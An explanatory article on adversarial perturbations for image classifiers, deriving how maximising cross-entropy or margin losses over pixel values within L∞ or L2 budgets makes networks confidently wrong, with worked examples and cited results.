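# Adversarial perturbations as loss maximisation: how small input changes make image classifiers confidently wrong

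## How an image classifier is trained and what its loss measures

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Suppose it correctly labels a photograph of a pelican. Someone with access to the program's inner workings can often compute a change to the photograph, too slight for a person to notice, that makes the program label it a speedboat with high confidence. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered photograph is called an adversarial example.

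Published examples are just as odd as the pelican illustration. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they altered pictures of various objects until a network labelled every one an ostrich. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, show a pig that a classifier labels an airliner. In *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023), an altered picture of a golden retriever is classified as a cabbage butterfly. The only significant edit needed to produce that example from a stock demonstration program was changing the name of the target class. All these perturbations were calculated using the same machinery as training, rather than found by trial and error, so the explanation has to start with training.

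### Images as points in a space

A digital image is a grid of pixels. Each pixel holds one number for brightness in a grey image, or three numbers for red, green and blue in a colour image. The classifier's input is a list of these values, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), scaled to run from 0 to 1. The n numbers can be treated as coordinates, so every image of that size is a point in n-dimensional space. This gives a meaning to the distance between two images and to moving an image in a particular direction.

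Most of the evidence on adversarial perturbations comes from three collections of labelled images. MNIST has the smallest images. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, half from employees of the US Census Bureau and half from high-school students. Each image is greyscale and measures 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a point in 784 dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 colour images for training and 10,000 for testing. *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, by Krizhevsky, lists ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels with three values per pixel, so it has 3,072 dimensions.

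ImageNet is much larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers of an annual competition collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had people label them by hand. Each image has one correct label out of 1,000, and the organisers chose the classes so that none is a subcategory of another. The most commonly used version has 1,281,167 training images, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*, and its classes include pelican and speedboat. The photographs vary in size, and a classifier usually takes a version cropped or shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that version has 150,528 dimensions.

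### From pixel values to a loss

The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which pass the input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products, usually applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, and passes the results to the next layer. The weights, together with some added constants, are the parameters θ. For MNIST, a network with a single layer, which is a linear classifier, has 7,850 parameters, made up of 784 weights and one constant for each of the ten digits. One of the networks that Szegedy and colleagues attacked had about a billion.

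The last layer produces one number per class. These raw scores are the logits z, and they can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities pₖ are all positive and sum to 1. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them does not change any pₖ. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability.

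Training also needs a measure of how bad an answer is. For a single image with the correct label y, the cross-entropy loss L is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. For example, a classifier with the classes pelican, speedboat and albatross might produce the logits 4, 1 and 0 for a photograph of a pelican. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the loss is −log 0.936, or about 0.07. If the logits were 1, 4 and 0 instead, the pelican's probability would fall to 0.047 and the loss would rise to about 3.07.

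The loss rose by exactly 3, the amount by which the pelican's logit fell. This is because the loss, in terms of the logits zⱼ, is log(Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) minus the logit of the correct label, and the swap did not change the first term. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the 1,000 classes of ImageNet has a loss of log 1,000, or about 6.9, on every image. A model that is confidently wrong can have a far higher loss, because the loss grows without bound as the probability of the correct label approaches zero.

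Training uses a loss instead of a count of errors because the count changes only in jumps. After a small change to a parameter, almost every image keeps the same predicted label, so the count usually stays the same and doesn't show whether the change helped. A label changes only when an image crosses a decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model's top class changes. The loss also responds to smaller shifts that don't carry an image across a boundary.

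### Training as descent on the average loss

At the start of training the parameters are typically random and the answers are worthless. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the N training images small:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

The standard method is gradient descent. The gradient of the loss with respect to θ is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the training program takes a small step the other way:

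θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the gradient and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. If the gradient's entry for some parameter is 2 and η is 0.01, that parameter goes down by 0.02, which by itself lowers the loss by about 0.04. This estimate is good only for small steps, because the gradient changes as the parameters do, so the program recomputes the gradient at each step. Using a million photographs for every step would be wasteful, so in practice each step uses the average gradient over a small random batch, a method called stochastic gradient descent.

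Backpropagation computes all the entries of the gradient together by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output backwards. The program first runs the network forwards and stores the result of every layer. It then calculates how the loss depends on the logits, uses that to calculate how the loss depends on the layer before, and continues back to the first layer. Changing each parameter in turn and measuring the effect on the loss would also give an estimate of the gradient, but with a billion parameters this would mean running the network a billion times per step.

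The first of these backward steps is simple with softmax and cross-entropy. The rate of change of the loss with respect to each logit is the probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. In the low-loss pelican case the three rates are −0.064, 0.047 and 0.017, so raising the pelican's logit would slightly lower the loss and raising either of the others would slightly increase it. As the probability of the correct label approaches 1, all three rates shrink towards zero and the photograph has less and less influence on further training. The whole backward pass takes about as much computation as a few forward runs, however many parameters there are. It can also continue past the first layer to the pixel values, which makes it possible to maximise the loss over the image.

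The model is meant to work on images outside the training set, and researchers check whether it does with test images that play no part in training. But the average in the formula covers only the training photographs. It has no term for slightly altered versions of each photograph, almost none of which will ever appear in a collection. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that researchers had tacitly assumed that, within a small enough radius of a training image, the model would still give a high probability to the correct class. The assumption sounds safe for most vision problems, since a tiny change to a picture does not normally change what it shows. Testing it requires a definition of "tiny".

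### Measuring the size of a perturbation

A perturbation δ is a list of n changes, one for each pixel value, and the altered image is x + δ. Researchers commonly measure the size of δ with the L∞ norm or the L2 norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, regardless of sign. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For an image with three pixel values and the perturbation (0.03, −0.04, 0), the L∞ norm is 0.04 and the L2 norm is 0.05.

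The L2 and L∞ norms hardly differ with three values, but with thousands they can rank perturbations in opposite orders. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, about 0.031, gives an L∞ norm of 0.031 and an L2 norm of about 1.74. Changing only one value, from 0 to 1, gives a norm of 1 by either measure. The second perturbation is therefore smaller than the first by the L2 norm but about 32 times as large by the L∞ norm.

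The budget ε is the largest norm that a perturbation may have. An L∞ budget lets every pixel value change by up to ε independently of the others, which keeps the altered image within a box around the original. An L2 budget keeps it within a ball, so a large change to one value leaves less room to change the rest. In both cases, the altered values must also stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image.

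Budgets often appear as fractions of 255 because an ordinary image file uses 8 bits for each pixel value, which allows 256 levels, from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are 1/255 apart, or about 0.004. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that, because the file format discards anything finer than one step, a classifier has no good reason to respond differently to two images that differ by less than that at every pixel value.

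Most experiments allow each pixel to change by more than one 8-bit step. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that the most common choice for CIFAR-10 is an L∞ budget of 8/255, or eight steps up or down. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25, which is 64 steps and easy to see. They justify this by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, roughly "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read the altered digits easily. For their best-known ImageNet example they used 0.007, which is a single 8-bit step. It differs from 0.004 only because the network rescaled pixel values to a different range. Budgets from two papers are therefore comparable only if the pixel scales match.

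A small norm is an imperfect proxy for "looks the same". Nobody would notice if a photograph of a striped shirt were shifted sideways by one pixel, but dark values would become light at the edge of every stripe, and the L∞ norm of the change could be close to 1. Mądry and colleagues list small rotations and shifts among the natural changes that a norm budget does not capture. Changes with equal norms can also look different. Adding 8/255 to every pixel value makes a picture slightly brighter, while adding it at one pixel and subtracting it at the next covers the picture in fine grain, even though both changes have the same L∞ and L2 norms.

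Researchers have tried measures closer to perception. Mądry and colleagues mention the option of accepting any altered image that produces activity similar to the original's in a hidden layer of a second network, but that network may itself have the flaw under study. Rozsa (2016) proposed a similarity score for adversarial images that draws on psychometrics, the measurement of human responses. Norms, by contrast, can be computed exactly by anyone, and two groups that use the same norm and budget can compare their results. Experiments on people are needed to test whether perturbations within the usual budgets leave human judgement unchanged. These experiments are discussed later, along with what the perturbations contain.

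### Adversarial examples and two kinds of accuracy

Given a norm and a budget ε, an adversarial example is an image x + δ such that the norm of δ is at most ε, the model's top class for x + δ is wrong, and the correct label is still y. A computer can check the first two conditions. The third depends on human judgement, but in practice researchers choose a budget small enough to assume it holds. The change can be visible. For example, an MNIST digit with a visible grey haze can still qualify if it is plainly still a 3.

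Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, including no perturbation at all, so it can never exceed clean accuracy. Robust accuracy is much harder to measure because there are too many perturbations to test. Under a budget of 8/255, each pixel value can take 17 levels, the original and eight on either side, unless it is too close to 0 or 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, which allows up to 17^3,072 combinations, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Researchers therefore run the strongest search methods they have and count an image as robust if every search fails. As Salvatore and colleagues note, this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better search might find perturbations that the others missed.

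The caveat makes no difference for a network trained in the ordinary way, because its robust accuracy is already zero. Salvatore and colleagues report that one such network, a standard design called WideResNet-28-10, has a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255.

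## Maximising the loss over the image instead of minimising it over the parameters

The searches that bring an ordinary network's robust accuracy down to zero use the same loss as training. Training adjusts θ to make the average of L(θ, x, y) over the training images small. An attacker takes the finished network and a single image x with the correct label y, and looks for a perturbation that makes the loss on that image large:

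maximise over δ: L(θ, x + δ, y), with the norm of δ at most ε and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

*Adversarial Robustness*, a set of tutorial slides by Mądry and Kolter, presents minimising the loss over the parameters and then maximising it over the image. Gradient descent finds "good" parameters θ for the first problem. The loss is also differentiable in the pixel values, so the same kind of method finds a "bad" perturbation δ for the second. In their example, the classifier gave the original picture a 91% probability of being a pig and the altered picture a 99% probability of being an airliner. That leaves at most 1% for pig, so the loss rose from about 0.09 to at least 4.6.

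The attacker's problem is in one respect easier than training. Training has to find a single set of parameters that works for every image in the collection, and a change that helps with one photograph may hurt with another. The attacker only has to raise the loss on one photograph and can adjust all of its pixel values, of which there are 150,528 at the usual ImageNet size. An attack also takes much less computation, typically between one and a few hundred forward and backward passes on one image, while training processes over a million photographs many times.

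### What varies and what stays fixed

The two problems involve the same three quantities, and an attacker may lack any of them.

| Quantity | In training | In the attack | If the attacker does not know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters θ | Vary | Stay fixed | Estimate the gradient from the model's answers, or attack a substitute model |
| Input x | Stays fixed | Varies, as x + δ | There is no way to fit the perturbation to the image |
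| Label y | Stays fixed | Stays fixed | Use the model's own top class |

Most research assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's parameters. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defends this assumption as conservative and realistic. Someone who can only submit images and see the model's outputs can train a substitute model on those outputs, compute perturbations on the substitute, and rely on transfer to the original. Mądry and Kolter also conclude that limited access does not give security. An attacker can even estimate the input gradient without a substitute or knowledge of θ. The simplest way is to raise one pixel value slightly, record how the probabilities change, and repeat for every other pixel value. For an ImageNet picture this takes about 150,000 queries per step, but practical methods need far fewer.

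The label is the easiest of the three to replace. A person can usually supply it by looking at the photograph, and a program can use the model's top class. If that class is wrong, the model already misclassifies the image and the attacker doesn't need to change it.

Without a budget, the attacker's problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the photograph of the pelican with one of a speedboat. The loss for the label pelican would be very high, but the model would be right to predict speedboat. Keeping pixel values between 0 and 1 does not prevent this, because an L∞ budget of 1 lets any image become any other. Even a budget of 0.5 is too large, because it can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The maximisation treats y as correct whatever δ does to the image, so it makes sense only if the budget is small enough to keep y correct. Mądry and colleagues therefore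 say that the set of allowed perturbations depends on the domain and needs careful thought in each case.

### The input gradient

To raise the loss efficiently, the attacker needs to know how it responds to each pixel value. The input gradient ∇ₓL is the list of these rates. It follows from the rates at which the loss changes with the logits, which are pₖ for each class k, minus 1 for the correct class. Let ∇zₖ be the list of rates at which the logit of class k changes as each pixel value changes. By the chain rule,

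∇ₓL = Σₖ pₖ ∇zₖ − ∇z_y

The probabilities sum to 1, so ∇z_y is the same as Σₖ pₖ ∇z_y, and the two parts combine:

∇ₓL = Σₖ pₖ (∇zₖ − ∇z_y)

The term for the correct class is zero. Each other term is a direction that raises one wrong class's score relative to the correct class's, multiplied by the probability the model gives that wrong class.

An invented example shows the effect of these weights. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph of a pelican the logits 4 for pelican, 2 for speedboat and 1 for heron. The probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the loss is 0.17. With one more decimal place in the weights, the input gradient is

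∇ₓL = 0.114 (∇z_speedboat − ∇z_pelican) + 0.042 (∇z_heron − ∇z_pelican)

The weight on speedboat is about 2.7 times the weight on heron, because their logits differ by 1 and e¹ is about 2.7. Suppose raising pixel value A lowers the pelican's logit at a rate of 1, raises the speedboat's at a rate of 2 and doesn't change the heron's. Raising pixel value B does the same with speedboat and heron exchanged. The gradient's entry for A is 0.114 × 3 + 0.042 × 1, or about 0.38, and its entry for B is about 0.24. Raising either value increases the loss, but raising A, which favours speedboat, increases it faster.

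To a person, a pelican looks much more like a heron than like a speedboat, but that resemblance affects the gradient only through the logits and their rates of change. The heron term could still be larger than the speedboat term, despite its smaller weight, if the heron's logit were several times as sensitive to the pixels as the speedboat's. The weights also change with the image, and the speedboat's weight in the gradient grows as its probability does.

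### Climbing away from a label or descending towards one

An untargeted attack maximises the loss for the correct label and accepts whichever wrong class comes out on top. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label t and minimises L(θ, x + δ, t) instead. The search now goes downhill, in the direction

−∇ₓL(θ, x, t) = Σₖ pₖ (∇z_t − ∇zₖ)

The weights now belong to the classes that t has to overtake. If the target is heron, the direction is 0.844 (∇z_heron − ∇z_pelican) + 0.114 (∇z_heron − ∇z_speedboat). Pelican has the largest weight because the model currently gives it the highest probability, and the formula would be the same if pelican were not the correct label. The weights add up to 0.96, compared with 0.16 in the untargeted case. When a model is confident and right, its loss is therefore nearly flat for the correct label but can be steep for a wrong one. With only two classes,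 the untargeted and targeted vectors differ only in length.

Carlini and Wagner study only targeted attacks. They regard an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate way of trying every target and keeping the result closest to the original image. The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target, so they measure it for a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest. Trying all 999 wrong classes for each ImageNet picture would take too long, so they sample 100.

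### The smallest change that yields a chosen label

The first published method was targeted and had no fixed budget. The abstract by Szegedy and colleagues describes the perturbations as the result of maximising the network's prediction error, but their formal problem is a minimisation in which the correct label does not appear:

minimise over δ: the L2 norm of δ, where the model's top class for x + δ is t and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

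The solution is the closest image that the model assigns to t. Because gradient methods cannot work directly with a condition on the top class, Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty, which is the loss for the target label:

minimise over δ: c × (norm of δ) + L(θ, x + δ, t), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

The constant c sets how heavily a larger perturbation is penalised. If c is very high, the image stays almost unchanged and keeps its label. If c is very low, the perturbation is larger than it has to be. Szegedy and colleagues solved the problem repeatedly for different values of c, using L-BFGS, a standard routine that estimates the curvature of a function from successive gradients. They describe looking for the smallest c that produces the label t, which looks like a slip, since a larger c gives a smaller perturbation. Carlini and Wagner restate the aim as finding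 the c that gives the adversarial example closest to the original image.

The penalty method gives the exact answer if the loss is convex in the pixel values, as it is for a linear classifier. The loss of a network with several layers generally has many local minima, so the method may miss the closest adversarial image, and the distance it finds is only an upper limit on the smallest distance. The method still produced an adversarial example for every image that Szegedy and colleagues tried, on every network they studied. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, the perturbations that reduced accuracy to zero had an average root-mean-square change of 0.058 per pixel, or an L2 norm of about 1.6. Doing the same to a linear classifier trained with an extreme penalty on large weights took a change of 0.14 per pixel, but that classifier also misclassified 20% of unaltered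 test digits, compared with 1.64% for the network. Carlini and Wagner later made Inception v3, an ImageNet network, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

A search for the smallest change is more informative than a search at a fixed budget, because it gives each image a distance rather than a yes or no. If we knew the exact distance from every test image to the nearest image that the model gets wrong, the robust accuracy at any budget ε would be the share of images with a distance greater than ε. But a search at a fixed budget needs no repeated runs to find c, and every group that uses the same budget is answering the same question. The two searches also tend to stop in different places. The search for the smallest change that yields t ends just across the decision boundary, where t scores barely higher than the next class, while a search for maximum loss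 continues past the boundary and uses the rest of the budget to push the loss higher.

Chan's (2020) machine-learning course lecture, *Adversarial Attack*, presents the minimum-distance, maximum-loss and penalty forms and states that all three have the same optimum under suitable settings. However, the penalty form can miss solutions when the loss is not convex, which is why Szegedy and colleagues call their method an approximation for neural networks. Chan's "loss" is also the difference between the target's score and the highest other score, rather than cross-entropy. The maximum of this difference shows directly whether the target can win within the budget, while the maximum of cross-entropy may not.

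### When the highest loss is not an error

Suppose an attacker on a ten-class problem can produce two altered versions of an image within the budget. For the first, the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.30 and spreads the remaining 0.70 evenly, so each wrong class gets about 0.08. For the second, it gives 0.45 to the correct label and 0.55 to a single wrong one. The loss is 1.20 for the first image and 0.80 for the second. A search for the highest loss therefore selects the first image, which the model still classifies correctly, even though the second is an adversarial example.

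The mismatch arises because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct label, while the model's answer also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. A loss below log 2, or 0.69, guarantees a correct answer, because the correct label then has more than half of the probability and no other class can have more. With K classes, a loss above log K guarantees an error, because the correct label then has a probability below 1/K and some other class must have a higher one. Between these two values, the answer can be right or wrong. This range runs from 0.69 to 2.30 with ten classes, and up to 6.91 with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. With two classes the range disappears, so if any allowed alteration of the image causes an error, the one with the highest loss does.

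Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give a small example in which maximising the loss fails to produce a misclassification, even though one is possible within the budget. Their classifier is linear, with two input values x₁ and x₂ (not limited to the range from 0 to 1) and three classes with the logits −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. At the starting point (0, −1) the logits are 1, 0 and 0, class 1 is correct, and the L2 budget is 0.8. The perturbation with the highest cross-entropy is (0, 0.8), which lowers the logit of the correct class to 0.2 and leaves the other two at 0. The classifier is still right, with a loss of about 0.97. Moving diagonally, by about 0.57 in each coordinate, produces the logits 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57. The classifier now wrongly predicts class 3, but the loss is only about 0.92. The diagonal move raises one wrong logit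 but lowers the other, and cross-entropy is higher here when both stay close to the correct one.

In this example the search finds the true maximum of the loss, but that maximum is not an adversarial example. The example does not show how often this happens in large networks. Ordinary networks are so easy to attack that the loss often rises high enough to guarantee a misclassification, as it did with the pig. The difference between maximising the loss and causing a misclassification is more likely to matter for networks trained to resist perturbations, where the highest loss within the budget may well be too low to guarantee one.

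### Separate objectives for the attacker and the defender

Robey and colleagues use the gap to criticise the standard formulation of adversarial training, in which the training program keeps recomputing perturbations against the current model. Researchers usually describe this training as a zero-sum game in which the attacker chooses δ to maximise a quantity and the defender chooses θ to minimise it. This describes the goal exactly if the quantity is the number of errors. In practice, as in ordinary training, researchers replace the number of errors with cross-entropy for both players.

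Robey and colleagues argue that this substitution is sound for the defender and unsound for the attacker. Cross-entropy, with logarithms to base 2, is never smaller than the error, if an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. A defender who pushes the loss close to zero therefore pushes the error down too. An attacker who pushes the loss up has no such assurance, since raising an upper limit on a quantity does not have to raise the quantity. They conclude that the players need different objectives, which makes the game non-zero-sum. The defender should go on minimising cross-entropy, while the attacker should maximise the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one:

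maximise over δ and over the wrong classes j: zⱼ(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ), with the norm of δ at most ε

If the highest attainable margin is positive, the perturbation that attains it causes an error, and if it is negative, no perturbation within the budget does. In the pelican example, the margins start at −2 for speedboat and −3 for heron. The gradient of the speedboat margin is ∇z_speedboat − ∇z_pelican, without the small weight of 0.114 that this difference has in the cross-entropy gradient. The attack runs one search for each wrong class, which means nine searches on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet, and keeps the result with the highest margin. A gradient search on a network can fall short of the true maximum, so finding only negative margins does not prove that no perturbation within the budget causes an error.

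Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, compare cross-entropy with a margin loss they credit to Carlini and Wagner, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. They use the same search method with each loss on 43 models trained to withstand L∞ perturbations. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy and 49.46% with the margin, so cross-entropy made the models look about 4.5 percentage points more robust. A third loss, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, lowered the average to 48.53%. The choice of loss made little difference for models trained against L2 perturbations.

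Part of the gap between 54.00% and 49.46% probably has another cause. The weights in the untargeted input gradient add up to 1 − p_y, so they approach zero as p_y, the probability of the correct label, approaches 1. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 doesn't change a model's predicted labels, but it can bring p_y so close to 1 that the computer rounds the whole gradient to zero. Croce and Hein demonstrate this on a CIFAR-10 model whose input gradient was zero at almost every pixel value. A standard attack on the cross-entropy had little effect. After they divided the logits by a constant, which left the predicted labels unchanged, the same attack found many more errors.

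The attack by Robey and colleagues also does well on networks trained for robustness. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models then available, its estimates of robust accuracy were within 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks, and it ran about five times as fast. But one of AutoAttack's components, a targeted attack that also compares logits, matched or slightly beat Robey and colleagues' attack on all nine models with the same number of steps. The results are therefore stronger evidence for comparing logits class by class than for this particular attack.

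Worst-case loss and robust accuracy can also rank models differently, even with two classes. Suppose two hypothetical models are tested on the worst perturbation of each of 100 images. The first gives the correct label a probability of 0.501 on every image, so its robust accuracy is 100% and its average worst-case loss is 0.691. The second gives the correct label a probability of 0.499 on 99 images and almost 1 on the last. Its robust accuracy is 1%, yet its average worst-case loss is lower, at 0.688.

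Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, prove that such reversals are possible at every budget above zero. They also show that a loss always ranks models in the same order as robust accuracy only if it equals a positive constant times the error, plus an amount that depends only on the label. Cross-entropy does not meet this condition because it varies among correct answers. Their theorems also cover attackers who may divide the budget unevenly among images, and they found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that the loss and robust accuracy rank in opposite orders. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) contains a related result for two classes. No convex loss, including cross-entropy, comes with a general guarantee that minimising its worst-case value also minimises the worst-case error.

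These theorems establish that a guarantee is missing, but experiments are needed to measure how much that matters in practice. Robey and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with their margin-based attacker and with the usual cross-entropy attacker, using ten steps for each. Under one strong attack, the best saved versions of the two networks had nearly identical robust accuracies, 44.32% and 44.36%. A difference appeared only with further training, after which robust accuracy was 44.12% for the margin-based network and 42.62% for the cross-entropy one. The margin-based training took considerably more computation.

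## How many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the output

Whichever objective an attacker uses, the budget keeps every pixel value within a few 8-bit steps of the original, and yet the perturbation has to overturn a confident answer. To explain how it can, Goodfellow and colleagues start with the simplest kind of classifier, in which a score is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

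Adding a perturbation δ to an image x changes its score from w·x to w·x + w·δ. The change, w·δ = Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ, does not depend on x.

Under an L∞ budget, each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε. The term wᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ is ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one. The best perturbation is therefore ε times the sign of each weight, and it raises the score by

ε Σᵢ |wᵢ| = ε m n

where m is the average absolute weight. The L∞ norm of this perturbation is ε however many pixel values there are. The change in the score grows in proportion to n, as long as m stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking picture. A linear model responds to whatever matches its weights, even when other content in the image is far stronger.

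Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation changes each pixel value in proportion to its weight, and the score rises by ε times the Euclidean length of w.

### The pelican's lead of 2

In the three-class example, the photograph had a logit of 4 for pelican and 2 for speedboat. Suppose the speedboat logit minus the pelican logit is a weighted sum of the 150,528 pixel values, plus a constant, and the average absolute weight is 0.01 (an invented figure). The attacker changes every pixel value by one 8-bit step, 1/255, in the direction that favours speedboat. This raises the difference by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9, from −2 to 3.9. Speedboat now has a higher logit than pelican, so pelican can't be the top class, whatever the logit for heron.

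The attacker does not need to change every pixel value correctly. If all the weights are the same size, changing 51,000 pixel values by one step, about a third of the total, would be enough for speedboat to draw level. Alternatively, the attacker could change every pixel value and get the direction right for only 67% of them. The wrong changes would cancel about half of the right ones, and the rest would still close the gap.

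Now suppose the attacker picks each sign by tossing a coin. Each term wᵢδᵢ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the average change is zero. The variances of independent terms add up, and each term has a variance of ε²wᵢ². The typical size of the total is the square root of the sum:

√(Σᵢ ε²wᵢ²) = ε × (Euclidean length of w)

If the weights are all the same size, a typical random perturbation changes the gap by ε m √n, compared with ε m n for the aligned perturbation. The aligned change is therefore √n times larger, which is about 388 times for n = 150,528, and the random perturbation moves the gap by only 0.015. To move it by 2, a random perturbation would have to change each pixel value by about 131 steps, half the range from black to white. The ratio is somewhat smaller if the weights vary in size, and is about 310 if they follow a bell curve centred on zero.

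Szegedy and colleagues measured this disparity on MNIST. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, adversarial perturbations reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise nearly twice as strong, at 0.1 per pixel, caused no errors on the training images. Noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images. Even with noise of 1.0, which made the digits hard for a person to read, the network still classified about half of them correctly.

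For the same reason, training on random noise gives almost no protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on images with every pixel value randomly raised or lowered by ε. It still misclassified 86.2% of images with aligned perturbations, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Most noisy images are no harder to classify than the originals, so the network learns little from them about the few directions that matter.

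### Threes and sevens

The linear argument can be tested without any approximation on a classifier that really is linear. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model computes w·x + b, where b is a constant, and its answer depends on whether the result is positive or negative. If y is 1 for one digit and −1 for the other, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b)))

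The quantity y(w·x + b) is the lead of the correct answer. The loss always rises when the lead falls, so maximising the loss means lowering the lead as far as the budget allows. The signs of the input gradient are also the same for every image of a given digit. One pattern of pluses and minuses is the worst perturbation for every 3, and the opposite pattern is the worst for every 7. (If the altered pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, some changes are cut short, but the best direction for each pixel stays the same.)

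The model misclassified 1.6% of unaltered digits and 99% of digits perturbed with ε = 0.25. This perturbation lowers every lead by 0.25 Σᵢ |wᵢ|, so the leads of almost all the digits must have been smaller than that.

The result confirms the arithmetic, but a budget of 0.25 is large enough to see. Tanay and Griffin (2016) object in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the result does little to explain how imperceptible changes deceive deep networks. They also constructed a case in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Their images are 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned weights near zero on the left and near 1 on the right. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach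 its decision boundary, and a person would also see that image as halfway between the classes.

If each of 5,000 pixels has a weight of 1, changing every pixel by 1/255 in the same direction moves the score by about 20. But a white half scores 5,000 and a black half scores 0, so every image has a lead of 2,500 from the midpoint. Both the lead and the effect of the attack grow with the number of pixels.

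In the pelican example, the photograph's lead is only 2, because most of its contributions cancel out. By comparison, if half of the 150,528 weights are positive, an image that is white at those positions and black elsewhere would have a weighted sum of about 750. A large sum of absolute weights makes a classifier fragile only when ordinary images have small leads relative to that sum, and the linear argument does not explain why their leads would be small.

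### Amplification through layers

Many deep networks behave almost like a single weighted sum when the input changes only slightly, though they are non-linear overall. Their usual non-linear function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no ReLU switches between the two cases, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The weights are the logit's rates of change with respect to each pixel, so its gradient takes the place of w.

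Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers choose nearly linear components because they are easy to train, and that this makes networks easy to perturb. They tracked the logits of an MNIST network while moving an image of a 4 in the direction sign(∇ₓL). The logits followed visibly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. From this argument they derived the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that adds ε sign(∇ₓL) to the input and works on networks of any depth. At ε = 0.25, the error rate was 99.9% for a linear MNIST classifier and 55.4% for a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a particular point.

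Depth is another possible source of amplification, because each layer can enlarge the differences it receives. Szegedy and colleagues calculated a limit on this enlargement for AlexNet, an early ImageNet network. For each layer k, they looked for a number Lₖ such that the L2 distance between two outputs is at most Lₖ times the distance between the corresponding inputs. For a layer that multiplies by a weight matrix and applies a ReLU, Lₖ can be the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. The ReLU doesn't raise this limit because it never increases a distance.

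The bounds for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, which apply the same small sets of weights across the whole image, were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11. The three fully connected layers had bounds of 3.12, 4 and 4. A difference that passes through all eight can grow by at most the product of these numbers, which is about 793,000. (The product leaves out AlexNet's normalisation layers, which have a bound of their own.)

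This figure allows for enormous instability but does not prove that any exists. A layer reaches its bound only for differences in a particular direction, and the next layer may shrink differences in that direction. Suppose the first of two layers doubles one number and halves another, while the second layer halves the first number and doubles the second. Each layer has a bound of 2, so the product of the bounds is 4, but together the layers leave every difference unchanged.

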